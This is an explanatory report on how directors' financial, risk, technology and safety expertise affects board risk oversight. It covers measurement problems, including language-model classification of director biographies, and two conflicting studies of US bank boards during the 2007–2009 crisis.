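# Technical and Risk Expertise of Company Directors and Its Effect on Risk Oversight

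## How boards oversee risk and where a director's expertise enters

A board of directors supervises a company's managers. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the company's strategy, and oversees risk, which means approving how much risk the company takes and checking that management stays within that limit. After banking crises, accounting frauds and fatal accidents, reformers have often blamed boards that did not understand the business. They usually propose appointing expert directors, whose work or training has given them specialist knowledge of the company's main risks. Whether such directors improve risk oversight is also a question for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and whose directors have to judge dangers that few people understand well.

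At a governance conference in May 2023, shortly after several banks had failed, a speaker summed up the reformers' case as "you cannot monitor what you do not understand" (ECIIA, *Summary Corporate Governance roundtable 11th of May 2023*, 2023). This is hard to dispute, but directors who understand a risk can also use that knowledge to take more of it.

### Boards, committees and risk appetite

Some countries, such as Germany, separate the supervisory board from the managers it oversees. Elsewhere, a single board often includes both executive directors, who also run the company, and non-executive directors, who do not. An independent director is a non-executive with no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange need a majority of independent directors, and under the NYSE's *303A.02 Independence Tests* the board itself must determine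 that each one qualifies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, commercial, banking, legal, charitable or family ties can prevent a director from qualifying.

Most independent directors serve part-time. FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* gives the example of General Electric, whose board met 13 times in 2015 to supervise a company with more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aviation to water treatment. Directors in that position depend heavily on the information other people give them.

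Much of the detailed work happens in committees, small groups of directors that each cover one area and report to the full board. An audit committee deals with the accounts and the auditors. A risk committee advises on how much risk to take and supervises the chief risk officer, the executive who measures and controls risk. The board remains responsible for the work it delegates to committees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the risk committee of a large US bank holding company must meet at least quarterly and include at least one member with experience of identifying, assessing and managing risk at large firms. The current Code of Federal Regulations applies the same experience requirement to the US risk committees of foreign banks.

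Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board has agreed the company may take. The most careful definitions come from regulators of banks and insurers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, distinguishes risk appetite from risk capacity in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Risk capacity is the most risk an institution could carry before breaching its legal requirements and its obligations to others. Risk limits divide the appetite among the parts of the business. Suppose a bank could lose $10 billion before falling below the capital its regulator requires. Its board might accept a strategy that would lose at most $4 billion in a severe recession, and its executives might allot $1 billion of that to property lending. Some risks, such as damage to reputation, cannot be measured in money, so the board states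 in words what it will accept.

The board approves the risk appetite statement, but the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help draft it and then turn it into limits. Executives therefore write much of the document that is meant to constrain them. A director who cannot tell a tight limit from a loose one has little to contribute when the statement comes up for approval.

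### How risk information reaches directors

Banks have the most formal system for reporting risk upwards. *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors, describes it as three lines of defence. The staff who make the loans or trades form the first line, and they must identify and report the risks they take. A separate risk management function, which earns no revenue, makes up most of the second line. It measures the same risks independently, adds them up across the bank and compares the total with the risk appetite. The chief risk officer reports the results to the board or its risk committee and should be able to meet directors without executives present. Internal auditors, the third line, check that the other two are working. Senior managers must also tell the board about breached limits, failed controls and whistleblowers' concerns.

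At each stage, somebody condenses the material. Ten thousand property loans become one row in a table, and the table becomes a slide. The Basel Committee wants reports condensed because too much detail would overwhelm directors, but it also wants them to flag weak estimates and the assumptions behind them. It expects directors to judge whether they need more or less information, which already requires some knowledge of the subject. Two divisions can each report that they are within their limits when both depend on the same house prices, and the slide may not show this shared exposure.

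Outside finance, risks often reach the board through less formal channels. An aircraft maker or a software company may have no chief risk officer, and an engineer's warning then goes up through the managers whose schedule it threatens.

### Four steps of oversight

*The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* (Hambrick, Misangyi and Park, 2015) describes how a director monitors well. A director who senses a problem asks about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the director asks again and asks colleagues for their views, then requests that the whole board consider the matter. The board acts if it agrees that a problem exists. This sequence involves four separate tasks: noticing a risk, interpreting it, challenging management and deciding.

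Risks can be hard for directors to notice because managers decide what goes into the board's papers. An expert knows what such papers normally contain and can spot what is missing. The law professors Yaron Nili and Roy Shapira interviewed board members and recruiters for *Specialist Directors* (2024) and heard that a board without expertise in a subject such as data privacy or AI bias usually deals with problems only after they arise, while a director who knows the field can raise them beforehand. Whether a board has someone who recognises a danger is also partly luck, because some dangers become important only when they are about to cause harm.

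Expertise helps directors interpret the facts they are given. A low default rate on a fast-growing loan book looks reassuring to a lay reader, but a former lender knows that new loans take time to go bad, so rapid growth makes the loans look safer than they are. Bank boards face a similar task when they review stress tests, which estimate losses under hypothetical bad conditions. The calculations may be correct even if the conditions are too mild, and a director needs some sense of how bad conditions can get in order to object.

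Many boards develop a habit of acquiescence, and each director takes the others' silence as a sign that all is well. A director who challenges management risks looking naive or troublesome, and so has to be fairly sure of the point first. Expertise reduces the preparation this takes. It also makes a director harder to put off with an answer full of technical terms.

A board can respond to a risk by lowering a limit, holding back a product until the company can control its risks, turning down an acquisition or replacing an executive. An expert director can say which remedies would work and what each would cost. But that director has only one vote, and the board can understand a risk and still accept it.

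Expertise does little at any of these steps unless the director has other qualities too. Hambrick and colleagues list independence, expertise, "bandwidth" (enough time and attention) and motivation. They argue that a director needs a threshold amount of all four, because a surplus of one does not make up for the lack of another, and that one person must have them all. For example, a board might have two members who understand derivatives, but one is the chief executive's old business partner, and the other, who is independent, runs another company and sits on three more boards. A third member is independent and has plenty of time, but is a historian. Between them the members have expertise, independence and time, yet none of them is likely to press the chief financial officer about derivatives. The model is a theory about who is able to monitor, and Hambrick and colleagues offered it as propositions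 for others to test.

### Four kinds of expertise

Expertise belongs to a subject, and four subjects recur in arguments about boards.

Financial expertise is knowledge of how a business makes money, records it and values what it owns. A retired audit partner who sees profits rising but not cash will ask whether customers are paying.

Risk-management expertise is knowledge of how losses arise and combine, and how to set limits on them. A former chief risk officer might ask what a single recession would do to the mortgage book and the construction loans together. This expertise differs from financial expertise, though people often confuse the two. A career spent closing deals teaches a great deal about finance but may teach little about limiting risk.

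Technology expertise covers the systems a company builds or depends on. A former head of computer security might ask how many customer records an intruder could reach with one stolen password.

Safety expertise is knowledge of how products and operations injure people and how engineers prevent those injuries. An aviation engineer, for example, would want to know what an aircraft does when a sensor fails in flight. Boeing agreed to add a director with this kind of background when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over the crashes of its 737 Max aircraft (Nili and Shapira 2023, *Expert Directors*, an earlier draft of their article).

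None of the four can substitute for another, because the audit partner may not know whether the sensor matters and the engineer may not notice the missing cash.

### How expertise can fail to help, or do harm

People fear familiar things less. *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), by the organisation scholars John Almandoz and András Tilcsik, draws on interviews with directors and chief executives of community banks. One chief executive said that a board with many bankers will "reach for loans a little bit more" because the bankers trust their own background, while people from other walks of life tend to be more cautious. The bankers themselves believed that "almost every deal is doable". They may sometimes be right, since expertise helps a director see when a frightening proposal is sound. But a board cannot tell well-founded confidence from overconfidence until the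 loans fall due.

Directors also learn assumptions from their profession. Almandoz and Tilcsik call the result cognitive entrenchment, and their interviewees spoke of the "baggage" of a banking career. If most bankers believe that house prices never fall across a whole country at once, a second banker on the board would probably reinforce that belief. Hambrick and colleagues, by contrast, expect two well-qualified directors to embolden each other to press a concern. The two claims are compatible if the effect of adding a second expert depends on whether both experts learned the same assumptions. Two experts can back each other against a chief executive, but they are poorly placed to correct an error they share. Nili and Shapira argue that a specialist from a field new to the board can break up groupthink among existing directors.

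The other directors may also defer to the expert because of authority bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the views of people who seem to know more. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had several financially sophisticated directors, and the management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld suggested that their presence encouraged the rest to defer to them. Nili and Shapira's interviewees raised the same worry about cybersecurity without prompting. Once a board has a cyber expert, the other members have less reason to read up on the subject or question what they hear, and the board can end up with one person watching a risk that several used to watch. A defender of expert directors could answer that the others would otherwise have deferred to an executive, which is worse. Nili and Shapira suspect that having an expert director increases deference, because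 directors trust a fellow director more readily than they trust a manager or a consultant.

Directors also advise managers, and much of the skill that helps them restrain a business can also help them grow it. A director who understands complex securities can tell managers that a position is too large, or show them how to enter the market. Hambrick and colleagues note that a director may monitor and advise in a single remark, such as by calling an acquisition overpriced and suggesting whom to consult. They also warn that advice can crowd out monitoring. Giving advice is more pleasant than monitoring, and companies often recruit directors for their contacts and counsel. A director who has given plenty of advice may sincerely feel that they have done their duty.

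A milder problem is that a narrow specialist who speaks up on cybersecurity may stay quiet when the board discusses the accounts, because directors tend to keep a mental tally of what they have contributed. If the company added a seat for that specialist, the board is also larger, which gives each member less reason to prepare.

### Whose losses count

Whether an expert director has improved oversight depends on whose losses are counted. Hambrick and colleagues compare a director with a large, dispassionate shareholder in the same position, and they define governance failures as avoidable events that hurt shareholders. The Basel Committee puts depositors before shareholders, especially at retail banks, and says governance should conform with the public interest. The Financial Stability Board asks institutions to weigh customers' interests as well as their duty to shareholders when they set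 their risk appetite.

These standards conflict because shareholders can lose no more than they invested but receive most of the gain from a successful gamble, so a risk can be worth taking for them and bad for everyone else. If a bank doubles its property lending and the market rises, the shareholders profit while depositors receive the same interest as before. If the market crashes badly enough, the shareholders lose only the value of their shares, and the remaining losses fall on creditors, the deposit insurance fund and perhaps taxpayers. A director who understood all this and voted for the loans may have served the shareholders competently, but a supervisor would call the vote a failure.

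Whether risk rises or falls under expert directors therefore does not by itself show how good their oversight is. Expertise can also have opposite effects on the two halves of risk oversight. An expert may be excellent at catching traders who exceed their limits but also persuade the board to raise those limits.

Safety failures can harm people who have no contract with the company. An airline passenger does not choose the aircraft maker's directors, and people beneath the flight path have no dealings with the company. Crashes hurt shareholders through lawsuits, fines and cancelled orders, but shareholders have an interest in prevention only up to the amount of those costs. If a crash would do $5 billion of harm and cost the company $2 billion, a safety expert who answers only to shareholders has no reason to recommend spending $3 billion to prevent it.

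## How director expertise is measured

Researchers have to decide which directors are experts before they can test whether expert directors improve risk oversight. They rely on documents, most of which the company wrote, and seldom interview or examine the directors. The same person can count as an expert in one source and not in another.

### Biographies and career databases

US listed companies send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting that includes a short biography of every director. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has also required companies to explain which experience or skills led them to nominate each person.

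Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, in *Director skill sets*, used these explanations to identify the skills of directors at about 1,000 US companies outside finance and utilities from 2010 to 2013. They listed key words for each of 20 skills and credited directors with a skill if one of its key words appeared in their description. The method picks up skills that a job title would not suggest. For example, the department store chain J.C. Penney credited a university president on its board with experience of human resources, pay and governance.

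The key words are crude, however. Any mention of "risk" counts as risk-management skill, and "investment" or "securities" counts as finance and accounting skill. "Safety" counts as sustainability, so the data do not distinguish a safety engineer from an environmental scientist. Every board in the sample had finance skills by this measure, so it cannot be used to compare boards with and without a financial expert.

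Companies also describe the same director differently. Adams and colleagues compared the descriptions of 1,295 directors who each sat on more than one board in the sample, and calculated an agreement score that averaged 0.62 out of 1. For a director with two seats, the score is 0.5 even when the two companies list entirely different skills, so 0.62 means that only about a quarter of the skills appeared on both lists.

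Commercial databases such as BoardEx record directors' employers, job titles, dates and committee seats. A researcher can use them to count a director's years in banking without relying on the company's own description of the director. But it is hard to tell from a job title what work someone did. A vice president at a bank may have approved mortgages or run the press office. Committee seats are also a poor guide to skill. Adams and colleagues found that, on average, companies credited only a third of a committee's members with the skill that matched its subject.

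### Skills matrices

A skills matrix is a table in which a company states which skills each of its directors has. No US rule requires one, yet Becher, Lowry and Wilson (2025), in *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, found that the share of companies in the S&P 1500 index publishing a matrix rose from under 5% in 2011 to nearly 65% in 2021. (European bank supervisors use a related table to judge whether a board as a whole knows enough.)

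The company chooses which skills the table lists, usually seven to nine, and directors typically choose which of them to claim. According to *Board Practices and Composition* (Tonello, Spierings and Hodgson, 2024), companies often let each director claim only three or four, and directors may favour fashionable topics over more important ones. The share of S&P 500 directors with a technology background rose from 20% to 38% between 2023 and 2024. Boards replace far too few members in a year to explain that increase, so most of it probably came from relabelling sitting directors.

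Nobody outside the company has to check these claims. Becher and colleagues compared the matrices with the same directors' biographies and, even with a generous search for related words, could trace only 62% of an average director's skills. For risk management the figure was between 40% and 50%. A skill missing from a short biography may still be real, and Becher and colleagues think matrices often add useful information. But they also looked for two signs of exaggeration:

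- A company has less expertise in some area than its peers, and a sitting director suddenly acquires the skill.
- A director sits on two boards whose matrices both include a skill, but has it in only one of them.

By either measure, companies inflated the skills of 9–10% of directors in a given year. They did so more often after poor results or under pressure from activist shareholders. Investment funds that do their own research seemed to discount the inflated skills when they voted on directors. ISS, which advises shareholders how to vote, did not, and neither did the funds that tend to follow its advice.

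Broad labels are a separate problem because they can be accurate but uninformative. Equilar's *Hundreds of Companies Disclose Board Skills Matrices* covered 307 companies in about 2017, which credited 75% of all their board seats with finance experience. *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, reports that some investors told the firm "technology" is no longer specific enough. Outside assessors can use broad labels too. The voting adviser Glass Lewis rates directors itself, but its categories, as described in *Assessing Skills and Experience on US Boards* (Wenger, Nolledo and Wendt, 2026), put financial, audit and risk experience under one heading, so a retired auditor and a former chief risk officer would get the same mark.

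### Language models as readers

Researchers can now measure expertise by giving a language model a written definition and asking whether each of thousands of biographies meets it. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood did this for the index company MSCI in *Enhancing AI Governance*, which covers 14,528 people who held 17,454 board memberships at 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries between December 2021 and June 2025. Three instances of the model GPT-5 read each person's biographies and voted on whether they showed substantial expertise in AI. Hands-on work in AI, a senior job in the field, regulating it, directing investments in it or an advanced degree qualified, but a bachelor's degree or a seat on an AI company's board did not.

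A written definition shows other researchers the criteria the model applied, but the model can only judge what a biography contains. Tufford and colleagues found no biography for 21% of the people in their study and counted them as non-experts. They identified 286 experts, or 2.0% of everyone in the study and 2.5% of those with a biography. Exaggeration is another difficulty. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) built a collection of résumés with inflated and understated seniority to test whether language models can tell the difference.

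MSCI's analysts checked 254 biographies by hand and estimated that GPT-5 was 97% accurate. This is a weak test. If 2% of directors are experts, a sample of 254 contains about five, and a program that answered "no" every time would be 98% accurate. More useful measures would be how many real experts the model missed and how many people it wrongly labelled as experts.

### One board under three definitions

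Suppose three researchers each count how many of a bank's nine directors have financial expertise. The first counts anyone who has ever worked for a financial company or in another company's finance department. The second requires ten years in banking. The third counts directors who chose finance as one of the three skills they could declare in the bank's skills matrix.

| Director | Any finance job | Ten years in banking | Declared finance skill |
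|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, a lender for 25 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired mortgage lender, 12 years at a bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Former finance chief of a supermarket chain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Former marketing head of an insurer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawyer who spent two years at an investment bank | Yes | No | No |
| Former bank supervisor | No | No | Yes |
| University president | No | No | Yes |
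| Software founder | No | No | Yes |
| Surgeon | No | No | No |
| **Experts** | **5 of 9** | **2 of 9** | **6 of 9** |

Only the chief executive qualifies under all three definitions, and a study limited to independent directors would exclude the chief executive. The former supervisor has never worked at a bank but may know more than anyone else on the board about how banks fail. The mortgage lender passes the strictest test but is missing from the third count because they chose property, strategy and governance in the matrix. If a rival bank had four experts under every definition, the first and third researchers would rate this board as more expert than the rival's, and the second would rate it as less expert.

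### Counting AI experts

Published figures on AI expertise differ for the same reasons, and also because some measure the share of directors who are experts while others measure the share of boards with at least one expert.

The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in April 2026 that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise by 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Its announcement gives the corresponding figure for technology expertise as 51% of directors in the main text, but as 51% of companies in one heading. Tonello and colleagues also referred to directors in their earlier report for the Conference Board.

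Another widely repeated figure is that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise. It comes from *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, for which Nikitas examined proxy statements from September 2022 to September 2023 for ISS-Corporate, a sister business of the voting adviser ISS. The study defined expertise loosely, counting any director who had held any job at an AI company, sat on an AI company's board, or earned a certificate in AI. In April 2026, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* still called the 13% figure recent and cited it alongside an MIT study of AI-savvy boards. Rizak and Lomax (2025) had already used the same definition in *AI in Focus in 2025* and found that the share was 20% in 2024.

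Other counts cover different companies. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) includes many smaller US companies and relies on company disclosures. EY counted any mention of AI in directors' qualifications at the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Such a mention could refer to having run a company while it expanded its use of AI, as Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) noted.

| Count | Companies and date | Who counts as an expert | Share of directors | Share of boards with one |
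|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI | Worldwide, March 2024 | Work or advanced degree in AI itself | 2.4% | About 20% |
| Tufford and colleagues | Developed countries, to June 2025 | Work or advanced degree related to AI | 2% | 25% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | Expertise the company discloses | 2.7% | – |
| Nikitas | S&P 500, 2022–2023 | Job, board seat or certificate connected with AI | – | 13% |
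| Rizak and Lomax | S&P 500, 2024 | Same as Nikitas | – | 20% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | AI skills the company discloses | – | 16% |
| Corporate Compliance Insights, on EY's count | Fortune 100, 2025 | Any mention of AI in qualifications | – | Nearly half |

The share of directors who are experts can be much smaller than the share of boards with at least one expert. MSCI had GPT-4 read the biographies of 24,035 directors in 2024 and found that 2.4% had direct AI expertise, while one in five boards had at least one such director. These figures are close to what independent selection would produce. If every board had ten members, each with a 2.4% chance of being an expert, the chance that a board had no experts would be 0.976¹⁰, or about 0.78, so about 22% of boards would have at least one. If experts always joined boards in pairs, the same number of them would reach only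 12% of boards.

The same calculation for the later MSCI study gives 18%, less than the 25% that Tufford and colleagues found. This is probably partly because their 2% covers everyone who served at any point in three and a half years, whereas the 25% describes boards in June 2025, after many had recruited an expert. The 25% was up from 15% at the start of the period. The study used each director's latest biography for all years, so relabelling does not explain the rise.

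Tufford and colleagues also asked whether boards had integrated their AI experts. Their test adds empowerment to the four qualities in Hambrick and colleagues' model of monitoring. To count as integrated, an expert had to be independent, sit on fewer than four boards, and either own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or be subject to a share-ownership policy. The expert also had to hold a leadership post or a seat on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk. By mid-2025, 14% of boards had at least one integrated AI expert.

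Tufford and colleagues conclude that most boards with AI expertise have failed to integrate it, but their own numbers contradict this. Of all boards, 25% had an AI expert and 14%, more than half of that group, passed the tests for integration. The tests are also debatable. When MSCI showed investors the results, they pointed out that European companies seldom pay outside directors in shares. An expert whose only committee dealt with technology would also apparently fail the empowerment test.

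### The selection problem

Even a perfect measure of expertise would not solve the selection problem. Companies choose their directors, so boards with experts differ from boards without them in other ways too. A bank that plans to expand into derivatives may recruit a former derivatives trader. If the bank later loses money, a simple comparison will link the loss to the trader, even though the bank planned the expansion before recruiting them. A bank already in trouble may recruit a respected risk manager, who then appears in the data alongside losses that began earlier. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and other measurable differences, but a board's plans and appetite for risk are harder to measure.

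One remedy is to compare each company with itself over time, using what economists call firm fixed effects. This removes the influence of everything about a company that stays the same, such as its location or a long-standing culture of caution. It does not account for the reasons a board changes. If the bank recruits the trader in the same year that it enters the derivatives market, the comparison still cannot separate the effects of the two events.

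Becher and colleagues used a comparison group to test whether skills matrices win directors more votes. They paired each company that adopted a matrix with one of similar size in the same industry that had not, and followed the pairs from three years before adoption to three years after. Support for directors rose by 0.6 percentage points more at the adopters than at the matched companies. But the adopters chose when to publish a matrix, so the difference might have come from something else that was winning over shareholders at the time.

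A rule change reduces companies' choice of directors. If a regulator orders every bank to appoint a director with ten years in banking, banks that already had one can serve as the comparison group for those that had to find one. But such rules often follow a crisis, when much else is changing, and the banks without such a director may already have been unusual.

Sudden deaths of directors are closer to random than most board changes. Because the board did not plan the loss, researchers can compare what happens to a company, or to its share price, after its only risk expert dies with what happens after the death of a director without that expertise. However, few directors die suddenly in office, and boards replace those who do. The change in share price also reflects only investors' view of the director's value to shareholders, who may have wanted the company to take more risk.

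Another approach uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to have expert directors but has no other connection with the outcome. Adams and colleagues tested whether having more kinds of skill on a board affects a company's value. One of their instruments was whether the company's headquarters lay within 70 miles of a major airport, since it is easier to recruit directors who can fly in. Suppose boards near an airport have, on average, half a skill more than other boards, and their companies are worth 1% less. If the airport affects value only through the board, each extra skill lowers value by 2%.

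Both steps can go wrong. An airport might help or hurt a business directly, and if it has little influence on the board, the second step divides by a small and uncertain number, which magnifies any error. Adams and colleagues had this second problem. Their estimate implied that adding about three skills to the board, a typical increase in variety, reduced the company's value relative to its assets by 32%. They called this "clearly too large" and gave more weight to an ordinary comparison, which put the reduction at about 2.4%.

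### How measurement errors distort results

Mistakes in deciding who is an expert usually make the effect of expertise look smaller than it is. Suppose banks with an expert on the board lose 6% of their loans in a recession and banks without one lose 10%, a true difference of 4 points. If a researcher puts a random fifth of each group under the wrong label and the groups are the same size, the "expert" banks will show losses of 6.8% (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10) and the others 9.2%. The difference has shrunk to 2.4 points. In general, the researcher finds

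estimated effect = true effect × (share of real experts among those labelled expert − share of real experts among those labelled non-expert),

which here is 4 × (0.8 − 0.2).

When experts are rare, even a small error rate can make most of the expert labels wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 directors are AI experts, and a language model correctly labels 18 of them but also labels 20 other directors as experts. The model is almost 98% accurate, but more than half of the directors it labels as experts are not. A study using those labels would find less than half of any true effect of expertise. It might well find no effect at all, which would be only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter.

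Comparing each company with itself over time tends to make measurement error worse, because the comparison relies entirely on changes in directors' recorded expertise, and many of those changes are not real. Adams and colleagues found that the skills listed for a director who stayed on the same board changed from one year to the next about a fifth of the time.

All this assumes the errors are random. If struggling companies exaggerate their directors' skills, as Becher and colleagues found, then companies that declare many experts will disproportionately be struggling ones, and expertise may look harmful when it is not. Adams and colleagues checked for something similar in their earlier data and saw no sign of it. Less profitable companies wrote slightly shorter descriptions of their directors than more profitable ones.

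## Financially expert directors at US banks before and during the 2007–2009 crisis

When US house prices fell after 2006, banks lost heavily on mortgages and mortgage-backed securities. Two studies of the same two years reached opposite conclusions about whether financial expertise on boards had protected US banks. One found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. The other found that banks whose outside directors had longer experience in finance lost less and failed less often.

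### More experts and more risk

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studied US bank holding companies, the companies that own most American banks. Before the crisis, those with more financial experts among their independent directors had riskier balance sheets and more volatile share prices. They performed slightly better than other banks in those years and much worse once the crisis began.

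Their working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (October 2010), gives the details for a slightly wider sample. It covers commercial banks, savings institutions and a few investment banks with assets above $1 billion, between 193 and 322 of them in each year from 2003 to 2008. An independent director counted as an expert if they met any of these tests, including before retirement:

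- They worked at a bank or another financial company.
- They held a finance job, such as chief financial officer or accountant, in another kind of company.
- They taught finance, accounting, economics or business at a university.
- They invested professionally, for example at a hedge fund.

Each bank's score was the share of its independent directors who qualified as financial experts. The average rose from 22% in 2003 to 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of banks had no expert. JPMorgan Chase had two among its 12 independent directors in 2006. Only 18% of the experts were commercial or investment bankers, while 38% were executives of other financial companies and 31% were finance executives from outside the industry. The score therefore measures general financial knowledge more than knowledge of banking or risk management.

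Minton and colleagues measured a bank's risk mainly by its volatility, the standard deviation of its daily stock returns, which averaged about 1.6% before the crisis. They adjusted for size, capital, board size, the share of independent directors, and whether the bank had a chief risk officer or a risk committee, and found that banks with more financial experts were more volatile. The relationship was weak in the whole sample and stronger among large banks (those with assets above the median of roughly $3 billion). At these banks, a 25-percentage-point higher share of experts was associated with daily volatility about 0.07 percentage points higher, or roughly 4% of the average. Banks with more independent directors tended to be less volatile.

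Minton and colleagues also examined the Tier 1 capital ratio, a bank's core loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Among large banks in 2006, the same 25-point difference in expertise was associated with a ratio about 0.4 percentage points lower, but there was no reliable difference in the whole sample. Expertise was not associated with the share of a bank's assets in property loans. The researchers suggest that boards may have more influence over how a bank finances itself than over what it lends against.

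Between January 2007 and December 2008, the average bank's shares lost about 40% of their value. One standard deviation more financial expertise on the board was associated with a further loss of 5 percentage points. When the researchers also adjusted for each bank's loans, deposits, property lending and mortgage securities, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant in the whole sample. At large banks, it shrank but stayed significant.

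Shareholders could have accepted bigger losses in the crisis if they had earned enough beforehand. In 2006, shares of banks with more experts rose faster in the whole sample, but the difference was small and unreliable at the large banks, where the later losses were clearest. Minton and colleagues reported in a later summary of the work that commercial banks with more experts gave their shareholders significantly worse returns over the full period from 2003 to 2008.

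In an August 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues reported that banks with more financial experts on their boards were more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the US government's main scheme for putting public money into banks. In the October draft, the relationship was no longer significant. Receiving TARP money is also an ambiguous sign of a bank's health, because a weak bank might need it and a healthy bank might take it as cheap capital.

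### More experience and fewer failures

Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, studied 398 listed US banks. They calculated the average number of years each board's outside directors had spent in the financial sector. The average was 8.8 years for the typical board.

The half of banks with more experienced directors lost 34% of their share value in 2007 and 2008, while the other half lost 46%. After adjustment for bank size and several board characteristics, an extra 3.8 years of average experience (one standard deviation) was associated with a return about 4 percentage points higher. Experience had no significant relationship with returns in 2004–2005 or 2005–2006.

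Failures followed the same pattern. In the half of banks with less experienced directors, 4.7% failed (about nine banks), compared with 1.0% (about two) in the other half. With so few failures, different outcomes at a few banks could have removed the gap. After adjustment for other factors, the gap was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard.

Banks with experienced boards were about as likely as others to receive TARP money. Among the banks that received it, an extra 3.8 years of board experience was associated with a bailout smaller by 0.38% of the bank's assets. The average bailout among recipients must have been about 2.8% of assets, so the reduction was about a seventh. Fernandes and Fich compare it with an average of 0.95%, which makes it look like two-fifths, but that average covers all 398 banks, including the roughly two-thirds that received nothing.

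Fernandes and Fich also examined how investors reacted when other banks collapsed. In the three days around the fall of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, shares of banks with experienced boards did 1.2 percentage points better than the rest. They report a similar gap around the collapse of Lehman Brothers that September, but the Lehman figures cannot all be right, because the averages for both halves of the sample are higher than the average for the whole sample.

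### Why the two studies disagree

| | Minton and colleagues, October 2010 | Fernandes and Fich |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the crisis comparison | 213 with assets above $1 billion | 398, with no minimum size |
| Measure of expertise | Share of independent directors with a background in finance | Average years outside directors had spent in the financial sector |
| Expertise measured at | End of 2006 | End of 2006 |
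| Share returns measured over | January 2007 to December 2008 | January 2007 to December 2008 |
| Adjustments | Size, capital, earlier returns, sensitivity to the stock market, board, risk officer and committee; sometimes also loans, deposits and mortgage securities | Size, board, whether the chief executive chaired it, executives' experience, institutional shareholders |
| Returns with more expertise | Worse, especially at large banks | Better |
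| Failures with more expertise | Not tested | Fewer |
| Bailouts with more expertise | No significant difference in who received one | No significant difference in who received one, but smaller amounts |

The choice of period cannot explain the conflict, because both teams measured returns over the same 24 months.

The difference in results may be partly due to the choice of banks. The median bank in Fernandes and Fich's sample had a stock market value of about $200 million, compared with about $500 million in Minton and colleagues' sample, by a rough calculation from their figures. Since Minton and colleagues' negative result came mainly from the larger banks, a sample with more small banks should show a weaker negative effect. It would show a positive effect only if expertise clearly helped small banks, and Minton and colleagues found no sign of this in their sample.

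The studies also adjust for different factors. Fernandes and Fich did not adjust for capital or for the kinds of loans a bank made. If banks with experienced directors had more capital, the benefit of that capital would be attributed to the directors. That might be correct, since building up capital is one way a good board protects a bank. But a cautious bank might both hold more capital and keep its directors for longer. When Minton and colleagues added adjustments for loans and securities, their negative estimate moved closer to zero but stayed negative, so the different adjustments probably do not explain the whole conflict either.

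The two studies define financial expertise more differently than they appear to. Fernandes and Fich counted years of service on the boards of financial companies as well as years of employment, and nothing in their description excludes service on the board of the bank they were studying. Much of the experience they measured was probably board service. In the sample of Minton and colleagues, only about 15% of independent directors were bankers or executives of other financial companies. Even if each had spent 30 years in the industry, the average would be about 4.4 years per independent director, half of what Fernandes and Fich found. This comparison is approximate because the samples differ.

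A surgeon who has sat on a bank's board for 20 years would therefore raise the bank's expertise score in Fernandes and Fich's study and lower it in Minton and colleagues'. The finance chief of a supermarket chain who has just joined the board would do the opposite. Both results could be right if long experience with banks makes directors more careful while general financial skill makes them bolder. Long service might also be more common at stable banks that would have survived under any board. Minton and colleagues attributed the conflict to differences in banks, adjustments and definitions, but did not test which mattered. Neither team applied both definitions to the same banks, which would directly test whether the definitions explain the conflict.

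### Why a competent director loyal to shareholders may favour risk

To explain their result, Minton and colleagues suggest that a director who wants to serve shareholders may prefer a risky plan to a safe one, because shareholders' losses are limited. If so, the experts need not have made a mistake.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, equity of 8, and deposits of 92 that earn no interest. It can choose a safe plan that will take its assets to 102, or a gamble that will take them to either 120 or 80 with equal probability.

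| | Assets | Depositors' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 92 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds | 120 | 92 | 28 |
| Gamble fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| **Gamble, on average** | **100** | **86** | **14** |

Compared with the safe plan, the gamble lowers the bank's expected assets from 102 to 100 but raises its expected equity from 10 to 14. Shareholders gain 4 on average because depositors lose 6. If the government insures the deposits, the insurance fund bears that loss, so depositors have little reason to object or demand higher interest. A director who looked only at total assets would reject the gamble, and would have to work out the shareholders' position to see why they might want it.

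The result depends on how much capital the bank has. If deposits were 84 and equity 16, shareholders would get 18 on average under either plan. With more equity than that, they would do better under the safe plan because they would bear more of any loss. So a low capital ratio leaves a bank less able to absorb losses and gives its shareholders more reason to gamble.

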